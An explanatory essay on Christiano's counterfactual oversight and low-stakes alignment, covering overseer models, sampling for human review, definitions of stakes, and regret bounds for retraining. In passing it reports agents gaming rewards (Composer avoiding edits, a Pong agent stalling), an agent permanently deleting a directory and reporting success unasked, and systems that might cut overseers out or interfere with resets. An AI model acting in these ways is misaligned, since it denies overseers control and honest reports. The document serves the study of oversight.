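# When a Learned Model of Human Judgment Can Replace Asking: Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Settings

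## Predicting the overseer's answer instead of asking

Human oversight of an AI system means that people judge what the system does and can stop or correct behaviour they do not accept. The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgment ought to settle whether an action is acceptable, such as a manager, a safety team or, in principle, a whole electorate. Because AI systems work faster than people, a developer may use a second model, the *overseer model*, to predict the overseer's answers, while people review only a small share of cases. A *fresh human answer* is a judgment that a person made about a particular case, rather than a prediction.

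Predicting the overseer's answer instead of asking saves a great deal of labour, but whether it is safe depends on how much harm a wrong prediction can do. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argues that retraining can correct prediction errors in a low-stakes setting, roughly one where no small number of decisions matters much. The argument does not hold where a single wrong approval can do irreversible damage.

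### Why people cannot review every decision

If a system makes ten million decisions a day and reviewers spend one minute on each, reviewing a day's decisions would take about 167,000 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of nearly 21,000 people. A minute is often too short. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that a good evaluation might take several hours for a decision the machine made in one second. Kumar compares this to an amateur chess player studying a stronger player's move, who needs a few hours, not a few minutes, to go through every alternative.

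Software companies already have this problem. When a programmer proposes a change to shared code (a "pull request"), a colleague usually reads it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company that set out in June 2025 to double its output of pull requests with AI tools. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

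The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The data also come from a single, unusually enthusiastic company.

The pattern is weaker in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source repositories of 224 organisations and reports that humans reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate has fallen below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any traces of AI appear in the data, so some of the shortfall reflects how these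 people already worked.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Discussions of supervision usually distinguish a system that runs without people, a system that does what a person tells it (a human *in* the loop), and a system that acts by itself while a person watches and may override it (a human *on* the loop). Christiano described another arrangement in a post on the website Arbital, *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do, had it asked. It works like this:

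1. The system reaches a point where it needs human feedback, for instance on whether to buy an asset.
2. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's figure is 0.001%, or one time in 100,000.
3. If the coin lands heads, the system sends the case to the overseer with the relevant context. The overseer may reply long after the decision.
4. Heads or tails, the system predicts what feedback the overseer would give if the coin came up heads, and it uses that prediction as though a person had been there and said it.

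Even when the coin lands heads, the system has already acted on the prediction by the time the human answers, so the answer does not decide that case. It is used to measure how good the prediction was and to train the overseer model.

At ten million decisions a day, a 0.001% chance of asking the overseer about each one produces about 100 questions. Spending an hour on each question takes 12 or 13 people, while spending a minute on every decision would take 21,000. Christiano considers this extra time per question important. Reviewers can investigate because no decision is waiting on them, and the turnaround can be so slow that he even suggests a "democracy-in-the-loop".

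He also prefers predicting the overseer's judgment to following a fixed rule. A rule such as "buy any asset whose expected price is higher tomorrow" fails when the asset is frozen, or when the purchase is legally or ethically objectionable in a way the rule's designer never imagined. A good model of the overseer would predict these objections even if no one had written them down.

If reviewers find no mistake in a day's 100 randomly drawn cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at the usual 95% confidence), or 300,000 of the day's ten million decisions. Thirty days without a mistake lower that limit to about 0.1%, or 10,000 decisions a day. Random sampling gives much less evidence about rare actions. An action that makes up one in a million decisions comes up ten times a day, but a reviewer would see one only about once in 27 years. For such actions, the overseer model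 has to extrapolate from other things it has learned about the overseer.

One alternative to choosing decisions at random is to pick those where feedback would reduce uncertainty most, which Christiano calls the "most interesting and informative decisions" in Kumar's article. The article gives the example of a phone that interrupts a call to announce a calendar event. Because the phone has never done anything comparable, an evaluator looks into it and asks the owner how he felt.

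But random selection guards against unnoticed differences between the cases a system trains on and the cases it meets later. A companion post, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes this problem in ordinary machine learning. If a random process picks cases for labelling only after the system has acted, and the system cannot predict the pick, then the labelled cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases must then behave well, on average, on the others. Selecting cases by the model's own uncertainty loses that guarantee, and it helps only if the model is uncertain about the right cases. A developer can do both, using a random sample to measure accuracy and a sample chosen by uncertainty to train the model.

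Christiano gives two reasons for not cutting the probability of asking the overseer to zero. One is that overseers need to stay in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to each person, not each machine. One person could look after thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions a day, or a month.

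His other reason is training data, and the amount needed depends on how much the predictor already knows. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without having seen examples of dropped boxes. A sophisticated model might do the same from very few direct observations. A weak one may need regular consultation to predict anything useful, although many similar systems can share the answers, so each needs to ask less often.

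He considers going further and asking the model what a particular person, Bob, would say if someone had trained him for the job, without ever consulting Bob. He sets this aside as less conservative. Real consultations give the model a concrete experiment whose outcome it has to predict, and without them nobody finds out whether its predictions were right.

### Two ways for the answer to be wrong

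Suppose an online clothes shop lets a model approve refunds in place of its head of customer service. A customer sends a receipt from a different shop, and the model wrongly predicts that she would approve the refund. Another customer sends a forged receipt good enough to fool her. This time the model correctly predicts that she would approve, but the shop still loses the money because the model has reproduced her mistake.

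Christiano holds that, with a strong predictor, every failure of the system is either a misprediction of the overseer's answer or a mistake in the answer itself. More fresh human answers will reduce mispredictions, but they won't help when forged receipts fool the overseer, because the fresh answers contain the same mistake. A better overseer, with more time or better tools, can reduce those mistakes. The rate of agreement between an overseer model and its overseer therefore measures only mispredictions. A model that matches a careless reviewer 99% of the time can still repeat the reviewer's mistakes.

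The counterfactual loop also helps overseers somewhat, because reviewers who see 100 cases can think harder about each one than reviewers who see thousands. Christiano suggests recording the context of a decision, having people deliberate on it at length, and checking whether the model or a person deciding on the spot comes closer to their conclusion. Where the model does, the objection to automating the decision is much weaker. People can still misjudge a decision when given more time, though. Kumar's article describes a person who criticised a chess program's move and later realised that the program was right, and judging systems gets harder as they come to know more than their evaluators.

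Both kinds of failure concern a system that cooperates with oversight. Christiano acknowledges that a flexible system with a motive to cut people out would have many opportunities to do so, and that the counterfactual loop does not change this. The predictor is another part that can fail, alongside the communication channel and the overseer's understanding of the situation.

### Training signal and gate

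A developer can use an overseer model as a *training signal*, which scores actions so that the system can learn from the scores, or as a *gate*, which allows or blocks an action before the system carries it out.

The best-known early use of such a model as a training signal is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents in video games and simulated robotics without giving them a score to maximise. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict those preferences, and the agent then trained against the network's predictions by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a numerical reward). People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched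 training on the true reward in the robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. Results on the Atari games were more mixed.

Code completion shows the two uses side by side. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, written with two colleagues at the company, describes how a competing product, GitHub Copilot, apparently used a small model to estimate whether the user would accept a suggestion and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. That is a gate, with the programmer as overseer. Cursor instead changed the suggesting model itself. In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for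 showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so a model trained on this reward learns to speak up when it has at least a 25% chance of being useful. The signal here comes from real users, with no overseer model in between. In a post on Composer, Cursor's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, defend that choice on the ground that models which simulate users "unavoidably" introduce modelling error.

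A training signal that scores one bad action too highly nudges the system slightly towards such actions, and later scores can correct this, whereas a gate that approves one bad action lets it happen. Software that approves coding agents' actions is a gate, as is an automated reviewer that stands in for a colleague before a change goes live. Christiano's counterfactual loop includes both gating and training, because the prediction helps decide the action beforehand and fresh human answers train the predictor afterwards.

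### Retraining, latency and distribution shift

The clothes shop now starts selling earbuds. Its head of customer service accepts returned shirts in opened packets but would never take back opened earbuds. The model learned from clothing returns, where an opened packet doesn't matter, so it approves the return of opened earbuds. This is *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of case the model faces. The model's good record on shirts is no guide to how it does on earbuds.

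The remedy is to keep collecting new human answers and retraining the model on them. In an invented example, the shop decides 20,000 refund requests a day and retrains every night. With Christiano's coin, it would ask a person only one question every five days, so it raises the probability to 0.5% and asks 100 a day. Earbuds make up 1,000 of the daily requests, and the model wrongly approves a tenth of those, at $40 a pair, so the shop loses $4,000 a day. Only about five of the day's 100 questions concern earbuds, so a reviewer sees a wrong approval about once every two days. If the model needs three or four examples to learn the rule, learning it takes about a week, and the shop loses about $28,000 in that time.

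*Latency* is the number of decisions a system makes before its developers retrain it on the outcome of the first one. For the shop it is about 20,000. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jain says that releasing a new version and gathering data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. That is very fast for the industry, but the model still handles about 25 to 33 million requests per cycle. Composer's cycle takes about five hours, but a short cycle does not help when the reward is flawed. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward did not penalize it for code it never wrote. Retraining on that reward strengthened the habit until people noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

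An agent's own learning can also cause shift. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent, as it improved, reached situations that those comparisons did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting feedback throughout training guarded against this.

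Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* treats this as normal. When the inputs change, a system may do badly for a while, but continued retraining on the new cases eventually corrects it. The total loss stays small as long as no single decision can do much damage. The shop can absorb $28,000 worth of opened earbuds. If one mistaken approval could have bankrupted it, retraining that night would have taught the model the same rule, but too late to save the shop.

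## What makes a setting low-stakes or high-stakes

Christiano (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The clothes shop fits this definition because even a dozen refunds make little difference to it. A *high-stakes setting* is one in which one or a few decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system. Some settings are high-stakes even though no money changes hands. If AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources away from people, a few decisions would matter a great deal, because nobody could retrain the systems afterwards.

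### The formal definition

In the formal version, a system receives inputs x[1], x[2], … x[T] and responds with outputs y[1], y[2], … y[T]. For the shop, x[t] is a refund request and y[t] is the decision to approve or refuse it. Three more quantities describe the stakes:

- U[t](y) is the expected utility (a number for how well things turn out overall) if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves well at every later step.
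- ρ (rho) is a bound on the difference U[t](y) − U[t](y′) between any two outputs y and y′, at any step. It is the most that one decision can gain or lose.
- k is the latency. Developers have time to train the system on everything up to step t before it has to make decision t + k.

The product ρk is roughly the most harm a system can do before retraining on its first mistake takes effect. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Christiano's target is to keep the system's total loss within a multiple of ρk of a well-behaved system's, so meeting it guarantees little when ρk is large.

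Suppose a refund decision can cost the shop at most $100, including the lost goodwill of a customer it wrongly turns away. The shop's latency is 20,000 decisions, so ρk is $2 million. The shop would lose that much only if the model made the most expensive mistake possible on every decision that day. The opened earbuds, by comparison, cost it $4,000 a day. A company with a billion dollars in yearly sales could absorb a $2 million loss, but a company worth $3 million would lose most of its value.

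The condition that the system behaves well afterwards separates the harm of one decision from the harm of later ones. It also excludes from ρ any damage that a good system could repair, apart from the cost of the repair. But ρ does include lost options. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should decline to act, points out that an early irreversible action in a task with many steps can limit which corrections remain possible. Suppose an agent moves the shop's customer records to a new database and deletes the old copy before checking the new one. The deletion does no harm that day, but if the new copy turns out to be corrupt, even a perfectly behaved system can't get the records back, so the loss counts against the decision to delete.

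### The same action in two deployments

These quantities depend on where and how people use the system, so "low-stakes" describes a setting rather than a kind of action. If the shop retrained once a month instead of every night, k would rise to about 600,000 and ρk to $60 million, even though the refunds themselves would be the same. If the shop removed the $100 limit, a single forged receipt could cost it as much as the forger asked for.

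*Designing for Doubt* compares a chatbot with an agent that can use tools. The two could run on the same model and have the same error rate. But a user can notice the chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, while an agent that makes the same mistake may already have made a change that nobody can undo.

Developers can also lower the stakes on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, adopt Christiano's condition on ρk and describe a deployment meant to satisfy it. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use.) Their system does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection, where it may use the computers freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research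 paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

An agent that wipes a disk in that datacentre destroys at most half a day's work, while the same command on the company's live servers could destroy years of it. The low stakes depend on the datacentre being secure. Buhl and colleagues assume sufficient security, and also that the system is not extremely superhuman.

### Catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano defined a *catastrophe* as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, a system acts in a series of episodes, and a judge can review the record of any episode and say whether it was catastrophic. The judge should call an episode catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation we have a right to expect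 it to handle. For example, an episode in which a lorry rams the self-driving car into the pedestrian would not count.

Christiano scores a system by its probability of ever causing a catastrophe and by the reward it earns if it never does. Even one real catastrophe counts as total failure, whatever the reward, so his method for avoiding catastrophes first looks for them in simulated situations. By contrast, ρk measures a loss that other gains can outweigh.

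Christiano says that alignment divides only approximately into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and that he doesn't quite know how to formulate the second part. Some settings fit neither description. A trading error that costs a company a fifth of its yearly profit is too large to ignore, but most companies would accept a small risk of one. A long series of small losses can also ruin a company, even if a judge wouldn't call any one of them catastrophic.

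### Irreversibility, error rates and importance

People often treat "high-stakes" and "irreversible" as the same thing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents know when not to act, discusses "High-Stakes and Irreversible Action Failures" under one heading. In one case, the instructions changed from archiving a copy of one file to permanently deleting every file and folder in a documents directory. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, deleted them all and reported success without asking for confirmation or mentioning that the deletion was permanent.

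That case is irreversible and could do great harm. Deleting a scratch file, such as a half-finished calculation that a program can redo in a second, is just as irreversible, but ρ is close to zero. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, estimates that about 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most such emails do little harm even when they are wrong, so the 0.8% is not an estimate of how many actions are high-stakes.

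Harm that people can repair may still be expensive. If an agent's bad update takes the shop's website down for six hours, at $100,000 an hour in lost sales, the shop loses $600,000 plus the cost of the repair, and ρ must be at least that large. For the billion-dollar company this is a small loss. A hospital might restore its systems just as quickly, but patients could die in the meantime. And if the outage also disabled the tools for retraining the system or shutting it down, the harm would last longer than the repair.

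*POLAR* (2026), a method for stopping risky actions by AI agents, scores actions by how recoverable they are. An action that another action can exactly reverse keeps its full score, one that people can only compensate for loses a fraction of it, and one that irreversibly uses something up scores zero. Permanently deleting a scratch file or a company's only archive would score zero on such a scale, so someone still has to say how much each is worth. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions on reversibility, on whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own files and accounts, and on whether the action gives someone else lasting access.

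The stakes also don't depend on how likely a mistake is, because ρ covers every output the system could give, however unlikely. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano imagined a system that works well except that, once in every quadrillion decisions, it decides to start killing all humans. A billion copies, each making a million decisions a day, would make a quadrillion decisions in one day. The earbuds model is wrong about opened earbuds roughly a tenth of the time, but its setting is low-stakes.

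The definition does weight each possible consequence of a decision by its probability, because U is an expected value. If approving a faulty heater carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million fire, the approval costs $10 in expectation. A setting full of such approvals could count as low-stakes under the 2021 definition, even if the people involved would call the fire a catastrophe under the 2016 one.

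A project's importance doesn't determine its stakes. Buhl and colleagues expect that some highly consequential deployments could be low-stakes, such as an early, very capable AI system doing safety research under careful conditions. The research might prevent a disaster later, but no small number of bad actions could cause one. A trivial errand can also be high-stakes, for example when an agent clears out old party photos on a server that also holds a company's only copy of its accounts.

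### Stakes and novelty

Novelty is about how closely a case resembles those the overseer model learned from. It can vary independently of stakes, as these examples from a shop that a $2 million loss would bankrupt show:

| | Familiar to the model | New to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Refund for a shirt in an opened packet | First refund request for opened earbuds |
| **High stakes** | $2 million payment to a supplier of ten years, at its usual account | The same payment, to an account the supplier has never used |

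The shop can leave the shirts to the overseer model and have people check a random sample. It can also tolerate the model's early mistakes on earbuds. The usual supplier payment is riskier. The model has a long record with such payments, and people can check it, but a good record only shows that mistakes are rare, and the shop can't tolerate even one. The case for asking a person first is strongest with the new account, because the record gives little evidence of whether the model would spot a fraud there, and retraining would come after the money had gone.

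A case can be new to a model because the world has changed, or because the case was always possible but too rare to come up in training. In the interview with Filan, Christiano suggests treating the two together, since a system that keeps making decisions will eventually meet the rare cases too. Ten years of ordinary payments therefore don't guarantee that the next one will be ordinary, even if nothing about the supplier has changed. Whether a case is new also depends on the model's training, so a change of bank account can be new to the model even if an accountant has seen a hundred of them.

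### Cheap decisions that add up

Suppose a million electric cars use the same model to decide when to start charging, and each wrong decision costs the owner ten cents. One evening the electricity company publishes its prices in a new format, the model misreads it, and every car starts charging at six o'clock. All million decisions happen before anyone can retrain the model, so k is at least a million and ρk is at least $100,000. This worst case is realistic because copies of a model given the same confusing input tend to make the same mistake. If each car instead had a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, the expected loss would be only $100.

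The ten-cent figure may also be far too low. A million cars charging at 7 kilowatts each draw 7 gigawatts, about as much as seven large nuclear reactors produce, and a sudden jump of that size could cause a blackout. If the overload comes faster than anyone can switch cars off, at some point one more car is enough to bring down the grid. The definition assumes that later decisions are good, but earlier ones may already have gone wrong, so ρ has to include the blackout that one car triggers. To find ρ, a developer needs to consider how much harm a decision could do after many other copies have made the same mistake.

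The same reasoning applies to a harm that has a hundred preconditions, each harmless alone. An agent might need to create an account, obtain a password, schedule a task and so on before it could empty a company's bank account. Under the formal definition, the first 99 steps cause almost no loss, because a system that behaves well from then on never takes the hundredth. The hundredth step causes the whole loss, so ρ is as large as the account's balance. The setting still looks low-stakes when described in words, because no small number of these steps seems to matter.

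A developer could instead penalise each precondition by a hundredth of the final loss, so that training would discourage the early steps. But that works only if the overseer recognises them as preparations, and each one looks harmless. Grading the whole sequence of actions doesn't necessarily solve this either. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves the top level of its scale for sequences of at least two consequential actions that grow steadily more severe, such as copying data out and then deleting it, so a hundred harmless-looking steps wouldn't qualify.

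Buhl and colleagues compare the number of bad actions a system is likely to take in one run with Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. For example, if the system takes 2,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them are bad, it takes at most 20 bad actions, well below a Z of 100. Because Buhl and colleagues can't tell which errors their oversight will miss, they assume that every error is as harmful as it could be.

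This argument depends on resetting the datacentre, because without resets five runs would be enough to collect 100 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the reset, or do harm over a long time through statements that are misleading but never technically false. They consider their overall argument weak with current techniques.

Harm can also build up without a decisive last step. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. Every decision there is low-stakes, but he thinks AI could still cause enormous trouble if people can't understand what those steps are doing.

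### Why Christiano prefers this to "outer" and "inner" alignment

Researchers often divide the alignment problem differently. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define the *outer alignment* problem as closing the gap between the objective that developers train a system on and the goal they have in mind. The *inner alignment* problem is to close the gap between the training objective and the objective, if any, that the trained system itself pursues. In their example, a system learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching the door, which is red in every training maze. Going to the door and going to something red both earned full reward in training, so in a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the system might do either.

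When a developer uses an overseer model as a training signal, the outer problem is whether the model's scores reward what the overseer wants. The inner problem is whether a system that earned high scores has learned to pursue the same thing outside training.

Christiano works mainly on something close to outer alignment, but he finds "find a good objective" too vague to be a research problem. He could assume that the objective is good and that the system is trying to achieve it, but the meaning of "trying to achieve it" is unclear in the blue-door maze, where more than one goal fits everything the system has seen. In a low-stakes setting, he doesn't have to settle that meaning in advance. The system may walk to red objects for a while, but developers score those attempts and retrain it, and the mistakes do little harm.

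Christiano also prefers to make assumptions about the world a system works in, not about the system. Calling a setting low-stakes means that nothing there can go badly wrong very fast. The assumption that a system will take on whatever objective its developers train it on is a claim about the training method, and Christiano compares it to a "magical ingredient". Researchers who rely on it may drift towards methods that depend on it almost entirely. He thinks that assuming models generalise correctly whenever the objective is good would have hidden a core difficulty, the question of how models generalise from questions people can evaluate to questions people can't.

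A training method can itself raise the stakes, so the setting isn't fully separate from the method. Learning often involves trying actions at random, and if the shop's model learned to handle supplier payments this way, each trial would put $2 million at risk. Christiano argues that a method that creates high stakes has to deal with them, because low stakes are an assumption about the original problem. He admits that the definition leaves some room for cheating, because U depends partly on how developers train the system.

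He doesn't expect the methods that eventually solve alignment to fall neatly on one side of any of these divisions. He uses the split between low and high stakes to decide what to assume during a particular research project.

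## Why later training can correct cheap errors

Christiano's argument that retraining can correct cheap errors rests on five premises, given here with the clothes shop as the example:

1. **One decision can lose at most ρ.** For a refund, that is $100.
2. **People label the cases that actually arise.** The head of customer service reviews real requests, including the ones for earbuds, so nobody has to guess in advance what customers will send back.
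3. **Developers retrain the system on each case within k decisions.** For the shop, k is about 20,000.
4. **The learner catches up after each shift.** Once the training data contain enough opened earbuds, the model stops approving them.
5. **The labels are good.** When the head of customer service marks an approval as wrong, it was wrong.

If all five hold, the system's *regret*, meaning its total shortfall against a well-behaved system over T decisions, is at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. This bound grows more slowly than T. Over a hundred times as many decisions, it is only ten times as large, so the bound on regret per decision falls to a tenth.

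Christiano can derive this conclusion for a simplified learner. For neural networks he argues informally that something similar should hold.

### Adding up the losses one decision at a time

The derivation is simplest when k = 1, meaning the system learns from each decision before it makes the next. Let y[t] be the system's actual output at step t, and y*[t] the output of a well-behaved system of about the same ability. As before, U[t](y) is the expected value of giving output y at step t and behaving well from then on.

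Suppose the shop handles three refund requests and would make $300 if the system got them all right. The system wrongly approves the first, which costs $10. Since U is calculated assuming good behaviour afterwards, U[1](y[1]) is $290. The best possible total at the second request is also $290, so U[2](y*[2]) = U[1](y[1]). The system gets the second request right, then makes a $5 mistake on the third and ends with $285. The $15 shortfall is the sum of the losses on the three requests, $10, $0 and $5.

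The same cancellation works for any number of steps, on average over whatever chance events happen in between:

U[1](y*[1]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])), summed over t = 1 to T.

The left side is the total regret. Each term on the right compares two outputs at a single step, assuming good behaviour afterwards, so no term can exceed ρ. The regret is therefore at most ρT, the loss from making the worst possible mistake at every step. For the regret to grow only as √T, the terms have to shrink as the system learns.

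### Where the square root comes from

*Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, adjusts a model's settings after each example or small batch in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a √T bound for the online version of this method when the losses are *convex*. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve, and moving downhill never leads to a low point that isn't the lowest.

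Let x[t] be the model's settings at step t, x* the best fixed settings in hindsight, f[t] the loss at step t and g[t] its slope (gradient) at x[t]. G is the steepest slope that can occur and D the greatest possible distance between two allowed settings. The proof is easiest to follow with a constant step size η:

1. Because the loss is convex, the excess loss at step t, f[t](x[t]) − f[t](x*), is at most g[t]·(x[t] − x*).
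2. A step downhill changes the squared distance to x*. The new squared distance is at most the old one, minus 2η g[t]·(x[t] − x*), plus η²G².
3. Together, these put the excess loss at no more than the drop in squared distance divided by 2η, plus ηG²/2.
4. Over all T steps, the drops in squared distance add up to at most D², because the intermediate distances cancel. The total excess loss is therefore at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.
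5. With η = D/(G√T), this comes to GD√T.

A serious mistake moves the settings closer to x*, and there is a limit to how much closer they can get. The textbook's version shrinks the step size over time, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance, and its bound is (3/2)GD√T.

The proof makes no assumption about where the cases come from, so the next loss may be completely different from every earlier one. This is the formal basis for Christiano's claim that distribution shift need not matter in a low-stakes setting. Since one decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, G is roughly proportional to ρ, and the bound grows roughly as ρ√T. This treats the distance D as a constant, although it may not be small for a large model.

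No method can improve on √T regret in general. The textbook shows this with losses that depend on coin flips. No learner can predict the flips, so every learner breaks even on average, but the fixed choice that turns out luckiest does better by an amount of order √T. Part of the regret therefore comes from comparing the learner with a choice picked in hindsight.

Labels may also be noisy, as long as they are right on average, so a random sample of cases can be enough. If people label one case in 200, the developer can count each label 200 times to stand for the unlabeled cases. For a learner that updates after every decision, the extra noise multiplies the bound by about 14 (the square root of 200). The noise affects the shop much less, because the shop retrains once a night and has 100 labels to average over by then.

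### The bound in dollars

The table omits constants and sets the latency k at 100 decisions. The last column shows what the owner would lose if every decision were as bad as possible.

| ρ | Decisions (T) | Bound on regret (ρk√T) | Worst case (ρT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| $10 | 100 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| $10 million | 1 million | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
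| $10 million | 100 million | $10 trillion | $1 quadrillion |

With ρ at $10, the bound falls from $1 to $0.10 per decision. A business that earns a few dollars on each decision can afford that.

When ρ is $10 million, the proportions are still 10% and then 1% of the worst case, but a bound of a trillion dollars is useless because no company has that much to lose. The system could lose $1 billion in its first 100 decisions, before any retraining takes effect. A low average loss over the next hundred million decisions would not help if those early losses had already bankrupted the company.

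The bound can also be uninformative when ρ is small. It improves on the worst case only once T exceeds k². For the shop, where k is 20,000, that takes 400 million decisions, or about 55 years of refunds.

The bound ρk√T can be tightened. If the shop treats each day's refunds as one decision worth up to ρk, there are only T/k decisions, and the regret is of order ρk√(T/k), which equals ρ√(kT). Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of this form for convex losses with delayed feedback in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*. It cuts the bound in the first row of the table from $1 million to $100,000. For the shop, it gives about $38 million over the first year, against a worst case of $730 million. This is still far more than the $28,000 the earbuds cost, because the bound must hold for the worst possible sequence of requests.

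### Neural networks are not convex

The loss of a neural network has many local minima, and gradient descent may end in a poor one, so the proof fails at its first step. Christiano accepts that researchers usually can't prove much of interest about gradient descent on neural networks, whether online or offline, but he gives two reasons for not being too worried.

One consideration is that poor optimisation hurts well-behaved and badly behaved models alike. He therefore wants a bound relative to the "best learnable model", the best one that training can find, though he calls the argument for such a bound heuristic. The other is that any satisfactory solution to alignment already has to explain why a well-behaved model is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one, and the same explanation would support the bound.

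Neither reply would settle whether the shop should replace its head of customer service, because the best model that training can find may still be worse than her. The second reply also makes the learning premise depend on the success of the research that the premise was supposed to simplify.

Theorists have proved versions of the bound that don't require convex losses. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) assumes that the developer has an optimiser that can nearly find the best fit to all past data. Refitting to past data every time is not enough, as an example in Hazan's textbook shows. A learner picks a number between −1 and 1. The first loss is half the number, and after that the loss alternates between minus the number and the number itself. The best fit to the past swings from one end to the other and is at the wrong end every time, while always choosing 0 would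 give zero loss. Suggala and Netrapalli recover an average regret of order 1/√T by adding a random disturbance before each refit. They also prove that no method without randomness can do this for non-convex losses in general.

Their result depends on the optimiser finding nearly optimal settings reasonably fast. They consider this a fair assumption, since gradient descent seems to do so in practice, even for deep networks.

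*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound directly for gradient descent on deep networks, comparing the learner with the best network close to its starting settings. For the network to fit arbitrary answers on n different inputs, the required width grows at least as fast as n²⁴. With ten inputs, that factor alone is 10²⁴. The theorem supports the premise in principle, but only for networks far wider than any that people build.

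Other results are negative. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies a game in which an adversary picks the inputs and the learner finds out the right answer after each guess. It shows that for some networks and some sequences of inputs, every learner's mistakes grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) reports that in a similar model, a learner can't guarantee a finite total error on networks with two or more layers, even if they have only a few neurons.

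At the refund desk, suppose the head of customer service accepts returns up to some exact moment within 30 days of purchase, and the model has to discover when. A malicious customer can always ask about the midpoint of the range still in doubt. Whatever the model answers, some cut-off in that range would make it wrong, and because time can be divided without limit, the mistakes can continue forever. But if no request ever arrives within an hour of the cut-off, the model will make fewer than ten mistakes if it always treats the middle of the remaining range as the cut-off.

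Daniely and colleagues prove their positive results under a condition of this type, a *margin*, which keeps cases some minimum distance from the boundaries the network draws. If a learner makes M mistakes under such a condition when every answer is consistent, its regret is about √(MT) when some answers are inconsistent. This is again the square root Christiano wants, and M measures how hard the task is to learn.

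Most customers don't choose their requests to confuse the model, so the worst-case results are probably too pessimistic for ordinary refunds. They are more relevant when someone is deliberately looking for a request that the model will wrongly approve.

### A comparison that moves

Hazan's theorem compares the learner with one fixed choice of settings, but Christiano's derivation compares each version of the system with its own well-behaved counterpart, which improves as the system does. He says similar methods can compare a system with a modified version of itself. He would also accept a bound relative to a single well-behaved model, the most competent one at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder to prove.

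A moving comparison is always at least as demanding as a fixed one because, as *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (2024) explains, choosing the best answer separately for each case does at least as well as making a single choice for all of them. For convex losses, Wan and colleagues derive a bound of order √(kT(P + 1)), where P is the total distance that the comparison moves.

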